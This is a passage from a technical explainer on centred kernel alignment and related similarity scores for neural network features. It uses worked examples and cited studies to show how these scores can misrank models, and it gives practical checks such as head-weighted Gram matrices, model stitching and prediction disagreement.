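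The second piece of evidence is that the scores helped to choose useful checkpoints. Huang and colleagues wanted a small set of them that would work well on tasks nobody had specified yet. They modelled the tasks as a Gaussian process, treating each task as a random variable, assuming that the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, and using the scores as covariances.

A table of covariances must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative variance. KA always meets this condition. Write each Gram matrix as one long vector and divide it by its length to get a unit vector uᵢ. The score between models i and j is then the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ. For any weights cᵢ,

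Σ cᵢcⱼ KA(i, j) = ‖Σ cᵢuᵢ‖² ≥ 0

The selection method looks for the set S of checkpoints with the highest mutual information with those left out, meaning that knowing the first group would reduce uncertainty about the second as much as possible. Trying every set would take too long, so the method adds one checkpoint at a time, always choosing the one with the largest gain:

gain(i) = ½ ln( v(i | S) / v(i | rest) )

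Here v(i | S) is the share of task i's variance that the checkpoints already in S leave unexplained, and v(i | rest) is the share that the other checkpoints outside S leave unexplained. The gain is large when a checkpoint differs from those already chosen but resembles those not yet chosen.

For example, suppose checkpoints A and B score 0.9 with each other and 0 with C. At the start, A and B each have a gain of ½ ln(1/0.19), or 0.83, and C has a gain of 0. The method chooses A first. The gain for B then falls to −0.83, because A already explains most of B. The gain for C is still 0, so the method chooses C second.

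Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value if adding a checkpoint never lowers the total. That condition fails here, because the mutual information returns to 0 once no checkpoint is left out of the set. Huang and colleagues found that the total kept rising for the set sizes they used, but they could not give a firm guarantee.

From the 34 checkpoints, the method chose roberta-base, distilbert-base-uncased, t5-base, bert-base-cased and bart-large, in that order. The researchers concatenated the five models' features for each word and trained a softmax classifier on them for each of eight language tasks, leaving the models unchanged. They compared the results with those from bert-large-cased, using the best of its 24 layers for each task, which other researchers had found by trying every layer. The five models together did better on all eight tasks. They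 scored 88.64 on named entity recognition, compared with 84.44 for bert-large-cased. The scores were 73.32 and 67.90 on the hardest grammatical task, and 97.57 and 96.73 on part-of-speech tagging.

Some of this advantage must come from using more models, since the five together supply 4,096 features per word, four times as many as bert-large-cased. Random sets of the same size are a fairer comparison. Huang and colleagues drew 20 of them for each size from two to five, and the chosen set was close to the best of them on most tasks.

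The researchers repeated the experiment with the 100 ResNet-50 networks described earlier, each trained on 30 classes from CIFAR-100. They created 20 new tasks, also with 30 classes each, but with only ten training images per class. Sets of networks chosen using the scores gave higher average accuracy than random sets at every size up to 20. They also tried choosing the networks that worked best on the first new task and using them for all the others. This was sometimes worse than choosing at random, presumably because those networks suited the first task too closely.

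### What successful selection leaves open

Good selection does not require feature alignment to match label alignment. The method concatenates the chosen models' features, so it benefits from avoiding models whose features duplicate one another, and KA measures this duplication directly. The selected sets could therefore do well even if the scores contained no information about how the original labels were related. Selection also depends on which scores are larger, so all of them could greatly overestimate label alignment without changing which models are chosen.

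The CIFAR-100 networks would allow a more direct check of whether networks that share more classes have higher feature alignment, because the researchers know which classes each network learned. If the label vector for an image outside a network's 30 classes is all zeros, the uncentred label alignment of two tasks is the number of classes they share divided by 30. Two random sets of 30 classes share nine on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so label alignment would mostly lie between 0.16 and 0.44. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison. They describe their assumptions as only partly validated and leave a fuller test on images to future work.

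The other experiments also do not compare feature alignment with label alignment, pair by pair, for ordinary classifiers with different label sets. In their tests against predictions and accuracy, Klabunde and colleagues, Khandait and Gerken, and Ding and colleagues compare models for the same task, and Shkolnikov fits every readout to the same finger angles. Dwivedi and Roig come closest, since they compared features with labels for different vision tasks, but many of those labels were whole images. The experiment with small models trained on mathematical properties used different targets, but it sorted the pairs into related and unrelated by design and did not measure how well their labels aligned.

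Such a test would not be difficult with CIFAR-100, whose creators also grouped its 100 detailed classes into 20 broader ones of five each. With equal numbers of images per class, the CKA between the two sets of labels is √(19/99), or about 0.44. Researchers could train one network on the detailed classes and another on the broad ones, then measure prediction alignment and feature alignment on the same new images. Repeating this with many other groupings would show whether feature alignment ranks the pairs correctly and how far its values are from the CKA between the labels.

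## How the score misleads, and how to check it

A feature score can be high for models whose predictions are unrelated, and low for models whose predictions are identical. Both errors can occur with the four photographs used earlier, of an otter and a deer by day and by night. Their three contrasts are s = (1, 1, −1, −1) for the animal, t = (1, −1, 1, −1) for the time of day and u = (1, −1, −1, 1) for the camera. Each contrast has a mean of 0 and an inner product of 0 with each of the other two. Every model below has two features. Its head uses the first, which has strength 1, and does not use the second, which has strength 2.

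| | First model's features | Second model's features | CKA of the features | Prediction alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | s and 2t | u and 2t | 16/17 = 0.94 | 0 |
| Case 2 | s and 2t | s and 2u | 1/17 = 0.06 | 1 |

The first model's Gram matrix is ssᵀ + 4ttᵀ. The inner product of ssᵀ with itself is 16, and its inner product with ttᵀ is 0. In case 1 the two models' matrices share only the term 4ttᵀ, so their inner product is 4 × 4 × 16 = 256. Each matrix's inner product with itself is (1 + 16) × 16 = 272, so CKA is 256/272. In case 2 the matrices share only ssᵀ, so CKA is 16/272. Repeating the pattern over thousands of photographs gives the same scores, so small-sample bias is not the cause.

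Both errors come from directions that the heads don't use. In case 1 the models share such a direction, and it accounts for the entire match. In case 2 each model has a different one, and these lower the score even though both heads use the same feature. If the unused feature has strength g, the score is g⁴/(1 + g⁴) in case 1 and 1/(1 + g⁴) in case 2. When g is 1, both cases score 0.5, so no threshold on the score can separate them, although prediction alignment is 0 in case 1 and 1 in case 2.

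### Low scores for models that agree

Case 2 is easy to reproduce in a trained network. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) take the features of a set of inputs and move some of the vectors a distance c in one direction. If the next layer ignores that direction, its output doesn't change. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the edited features approaches

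ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖μ‖²/V × √R

Here ρ is the share of inputs left in place, μ is the mean of their centred feature vectors, V is the total variance of the original features, and R is their participation ratio. When c is very large, the edited Gram matrix reflects little except which inputs moved, so the score depends on how clearly the original features separated those inputs from the rest.

For example, suppose a ten-class model has fully collapsed on a balanced set of photographs, and the features of one class move far away in a direction that the head ignores. CKA falls to 1/3, but every prediction stays the same. With 10,000 photographs and an R of 50, moving the features of just one typical photograph far enough lowers CKA to about 0.0007.

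In a test on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Davari and colleagues moved a whole class without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier fitted to the features. The score between the original and moved features soon fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. A single image had to move much further to have a comparable effect.

They also changed the scores by training a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy further, so that it kept its original outputs while the table of CKA scores between its layers matched a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised all the scores and 85.4% after they lowered them all. They also made the table resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved away in a single direction, as in the theorem, although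 the training objective did not require this.

This experiment suggests that a developer could disguise or fake a relation between two published models, although it compared layers within one network, and similar accuracy does not guarantee identical predictions. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, for example with open-source pretrained models. They also say that some of these edits may not arise in many applications.

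Two networks can also end up with different features but the same function without anyone intending it, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the optimal solutions for networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but it changes the hidden features from W₁x to QW₁x and usually changes their Gram matrix. The hidden layer can also carry variation that is irrelevant to the task. These freedoms let Braun and colleagues choose an optimal solution whose hidden features formed the outline of an elephant.

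Keeping the features and weights small removes this freedom. The optimal solutions that minimise the sum of the squared hidden features and squared second-layer weights all have the same feature Gram matrix, which is the matrix square root of the output Gram matrix. The two matrices are therefore not generally proportional. For example, if the outputs vary with strengths 4 and 1 in two directions, the features vary with strengths 2 and 1, and the head supplies the remaining factors of 2 and 1. Feature alignment can thus differ from prediction alignment even when the features contain nothing irrelevant.

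A model can be accurate on new inputs even if its hidden features contain variation that is irrelevant to the task. Braun and colleagues show that low generalisation error and robustness to noisy inputs don't force the hidden features to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the weights does.

Nonlinear networks can also be changed without altering the function they compute. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in networks with one hidden layer. All of them amount to rescaling features, duplicating them, or adding features whose effects on the output cancel. Wider networks allow a larger range of similarity scores with a fixed reference, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. For up to about 3,000 small colour images, the Gram matrix can usually have a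 correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference. However, the width that guarantees this for 1,000 images is about 500,000 neurons more than the function needs, so the result does not show how much scores typically vary.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies another source of such differences. Symmetries in the inputs produce families of functionally equivalent features that are not rotations of one another, so their Gram matrices differ.

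For CKA itself, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a simple proof in *Contravariance Theory*. Two networks compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated features. The first holds M copies of one feature and a single copy of the other, and the second does the reverse. Each network divides the outgoing weight equally among the copies, so the outputs are identical. With both features scaled to the same variance, the CKA is

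2M/(M² + 1)

This is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Both networks use both features here, so uneven stretching alone causes the error. If the two features have perpendicular outgoing weights of equal length, ten copies give a condition number of √10, about 3.2.

Yamins and Nayebi also show how to recover the match. They remove features that add nothing to the next layer, merge copies, and scale each remaining feature to the same length. CKA returns to 1 if the two networks' layers before and after this point are related by linear maps with added constants, and if the remaining features all matter to the next layer. But finding the unused features requires the next layer's weights. At the last layer those weights are the head, and anyone who has both heads can compare the predictions directly. The charity could still merge features that are nearly perfectly correlated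 and see whether its score changes.

Ordinary training may do some of this cleaning. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the version of a network with the smallest weights has no redundant features and scales the rest according to how much they contribute to the function. Developers often penalise large weights, which pushes models in this direction, but the proof doesn't show how close they get.

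Another kind of mismatch comes from superposition, where a model represents more properties of its inputs than it has features by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyses two models that represent the same p properties in d features each. If the properties are uncorrelated with equal variance, and each model's directions are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the CKA is about d/(p + d + 1). For 8,192 properties in 2,048 features, that is 0.20.

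A low score of this kind does not necessarily mean that information is missing. If each input has only k of the p properties, a suitable decoder can recover them from on the order of k ln(p/k) features, or about 120 when k is 20. Even a linear head can often detect one property. In the same example, if properties are equally strong when present, a readout along one property's direction gives a signal about ten times the typical interference from the others. Two such heads, each followed by a threshold, could therefore produce nearly the same labels despite the CKA of 0.20.

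Superposition can also change a ranking. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, two models that shared only some of their properties could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair compressed its properties more heavily.

### High scores for models that differ

Conversely, the score can stay high despite a large change in function when a small part of the features determines the predictions. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compares a network that labels every pixel of an image before and after it learned new classes. The researchers used two training methods designed to preserve what the network had already learned. In the later layers, CKA showed only a minor change, but a stitching test, which checks whether one network can use the other's features, showed a severe effect on function. CKA was similarly insensitive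 to small directions in the deletion test by Ding and colleagues.

A result by Yamins and Nayebi indicates how high CKA must be to rule out a large mismatch. Suppose one may rotate the first model's features and rescale them by a single factor to fit the second model's. Rewritten as a share of the second model's variance, their bound says that the mismatch is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA)/R)

R is the second model's participation ratio, and r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after scaling them to the same size. In case 1, r is 2 and R is 25/17. The bound and the actual mismatch are both 0.4, even though CKA is 0.94. For two models with 2,048 features each, r can reach 4,096. At that rank, if R is 50, guaranteeing a mismatch below 10% requires a CKA above about 0.9999. Even then, the remaining mismatch could lie in the direction that a head uses.

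Models can also match on the probe inputs but behave differently on others. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 networks on handwritten digits and another 20 with an additional objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Both also had a mean CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks, so the score did not reflect the change. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8% accurate and the specialised ones 28.2%. The gap is small, but a user whose cameras often produce blurred pictures should include some in the probe set.

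### With both heads: compare the predictions

If both heads are available, the most direct check is to compute prediction alignment on the same inputs. For predicted labels, this requires only a table of how often each pair of labels occurs together. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of photographs with label i from the first model and label j from the second, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the totals for each label. For m photographs, the numerator of CKA is

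Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ − aᵢbⱼ/m)²

Each term compares a count with the count expected if the two labellings were unrelated. The denominator uses the same calculation for each model paired with itself. For example, a species model and a habitat model might give these labels to 100 photographs:

| | Riverbank | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Otter | 40 | 10 |
| Deer | 10 | 40 |

Every expected count is 25, so the numerator is 4 × 15² = 900. Each model compared with itself gives 4 × 25² = 2,500, so CKA is 900/2,500 = 0.36. This may seem low when 80% of the photographs follow the same pairing of labels, so it helps to report the table as well as the score.

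A second check finds out how much the ignored directions affected the feature score. It replaces the feature Gram matrix FFᵀ with the head-weighted Gram matrix

F MᵀM Fᵀ

where M is the head's weight matrix. Huang and colleagues store one input per column instead of one per row, so in their notation this would be FᵀMᵀMF. In the worked cases, a head that produces the logits s and −s has

```
M  =   1  0        MᵀM  =  2  0
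      −1  0                0  0
```

The second feature disappears, leaving 2ssᵀ. For the head that reads u, the result is 2uuᵀ. The corrected CKA is 0 in case 1 and 1 in case 2, which matches the prediction alignment in both cases.

With centred features, this is the logit Gram matrix used earlier, but writing it in terms of MᵀM can save memory when a head has many outputs. If C = F₁ᵀF₂ and Gᵢ = MᵢᵀMᵢ, the numerator of CKA is

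Tr(G₁ C G₂ Cᵀ)

Pythia-1B's head has 50,304 outputs and 2,048 inputs, so G takes 17 MB, while the logits for 20,000 tokens take 4 GB. It is best to subtract the mean row from M first, as with the condition number. The result still describes logits, so a user who cares about the final labels should rely on the comparison of labels.

The third check is the condition number, which helps to explain why the feature and prediction scores differ:

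1. Subtract the mean row from M.
2. Find the principal components of the centred features, and keep those with more variance than numerical error could produce.
3. Multiply M by the matrix whose columns are these components.
4. Divide the largest singular value of the product by the smallest.

The head in both worked cases has an infinite condition number, but so would a head that ignores only a tiny amount of variation. The user should therefore also calculate the CKA between each model's own features and its logits. This CKA is close to 1 when the head ignores very little, but in the worked cases it is 1/√17, or about 0.24, which shows that the features are a poor substitute for the logits.

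### With a shared label set: measure disagreement

If the models use the same labels, the user can compare their outputs class by class. Prediction disagreement considers only the labels, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence also takes confidence into account. For predicted probabilities p and q with average r = (p + q)/2, it is

½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r)

It ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69), and the user averages it over the inputs. Neither measure needs true labels. Klabunde and colleagues note that output-based measures require the classes to be in the same order, but that many need no access to a model's internals. Those measures therefore work even when a provider returns only predictions.

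Label disagreement and divergence can conflict. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives "otter" a probability of 0.51 while the other gives it 0.49. The labels differ, but the divergence is only 0.0002. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51, the labels agree, but the divergence is 0.19. Disagreement matters more than divergence when someone will act on the label alone, but less when they will use the probabilities.

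Common classes can make disagreement look low. If two unrelated models each label 90% of photographs "deer" and the rest "otter", they disagree on only 18%. The user can find this baseline by shuffling one model's predictions and recalculating the disagreement.

### With one head: stitch the models together

The stitching experiment described earlier measured accuracy, but the same method can test whether predictions agree. It requires only one head and no true labels:

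1. Run both models on the same inputs and divide the inputs into two sets.
2. On the first set, fit a linear map, with an added constant, from the first model's features to the second's.
3. On the second set, pass the mapped features through the second model's head.
4. Compare the resulting predictions with the second model's own predictions.

Fitting and testing the map on separate sets of photographs is essential because a map from 2,048 features can usually fit 1,000 photographs perfectly, whether or not the models are related. Penalizing large weights also helps when photographs are scarce.

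Stitching gives the right answer in both worked cases. In case 1, the first model has no feature for the camera, so the stitched head receives nothing it can use. In case 2, both models have the animal feature, so the stitched model reproduces the second model's predictions exactly. Unlike CKA, stitching can also give different results depending on which model supplies the features. For example, a habitat head may work on species features even if a species head cannot work on habitat features.

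Successful stitching shows that the first model's features contain the information the second model's head uses, but not that the first model's own head uses it. Suppose both models have features for the animal and the camera, but one head uses only the animal features and the other only the camera features. Stitching works perfectly in both directions, even though the models' predictions are unrelated.

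Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare fitting the map to the true labels, to the second model's predictions, and to the second model's features. Only the first needs labels. They warn that matching predictions can overstate similarity, because the map may exploit irregularities in how the second model makes decisions, and that matching features can understate it, because the match includes directions that later layers don't use. The second concern largely disappears for an unrestricted least-squares map into a linear head, because the map that best fits the features then also gives the best least-squares fit to the logits.

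A harder problem is that models using different cues can still be compatible. For example, a classifier head for otters can work with a feature for water because otters and water usually appear together. To address this, Athanasiadis and colleagues use generated images that have almost the same features in the first model as real ones. These images are much like those in the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier. They fit the map on the generated images and test it on real ones. If the second model is sensitive to something that the first is not, it may process a generated image differently from the real one, and the map will then work badly on real images.

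The tests used ResNet-18 image classifiers, including models trained to rely on different cues. The new method revealed differences that ordinary stitching had hidden. It also measured less similarity than earlier work had suggested between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs. Generating the images requires gradients through the first model, so the method works with downloaded models but not with a service that returns only features.

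### Without heads: test the method on similar models

If both heads are missing, no calculation on the features alone can establish which directions the heads used. The charity can still test how well feature alignment predicts prediction alignment for similar models. It could take ten public image classifiers with published heads and varied label sets, preferably with the same architectures and kind of training as its own two, and calculate both alignments for all 45 pairs on its own photographs. If pairs with feature scores between 0.6 and 0.7 have prediction alignments anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, a score of 0.65 for the charity's own models is very little help in estimating their prediction alignment. The score is more useful if those prediction alignments all lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The range will be approximate because the 45 pairs involve only ten models.

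The charity can also test whether one direction dominates the score by removing the largest principal component from each model's features and computing CKA again. In the worked cases, this corrects the score from 0.94 to 0 and from 0.06 to 1, because each head ignores the largest component. In another model, the head may read that component, so the new score is not automatically better. If the score changes a lot, the charity should look at photographs from both ends of the removed component. If they differ in time of day, and neither model's documentation suggests a reason for the model to predict time of day, the original score probably reflects nuisance variation.

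A similar test is to remove the 1% of photographs with the longest centred feature vectors and recompute the score. If the score changes sharply, a few outliers may have been distorting it. Plotting the first two principal components can reveal a larger group of feature vectors that has moved away from the rest, as in the networks that Davari and colleagues altered.

Liu and colleagues address superposition with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's features as a longer vector with only a few active entries. Comparing these vectors raised the measured alignment between pretrained vision models. Training the autoencoders requires no labels or heads, but it may need far more photographs than CKA does. A high score after this step shows that the models represent similar properties, but not which of those properties the missing heads use.

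| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High feature alignment, low prediction alignment | The models share variation that their heads ignore, or their heads read different features | Head-weighted Gram matrix |
| Low feature alignment, high prediction alignment | Each model has different nuisance variation, or its head is uneven | Head-weighted Gram matrix and condition number |
| Low feature alignment, but stitching works in both directions | Rescaled or duplicated features, or different nuisance variation | Merge near-copies and recompute |
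| Stitching works, but predictions are unrelated | The heads use different parts of the shared information | Compare predictions from both heads |
| Removing the largest component changes the score greatly | One direction dominates | Inspect photographs from both ends of that component |
| Removing a few inputs changes the score greatly | Outliers | Plot the features and report both scores |
| High score on ordinary inputs, low score on blurred or unusual ones | The models use different cues that usually occur together | Add inputs that separate the cues |
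| High scores even for shuffled pairings | Small-sample bias | Debiased CKA with more inputs |
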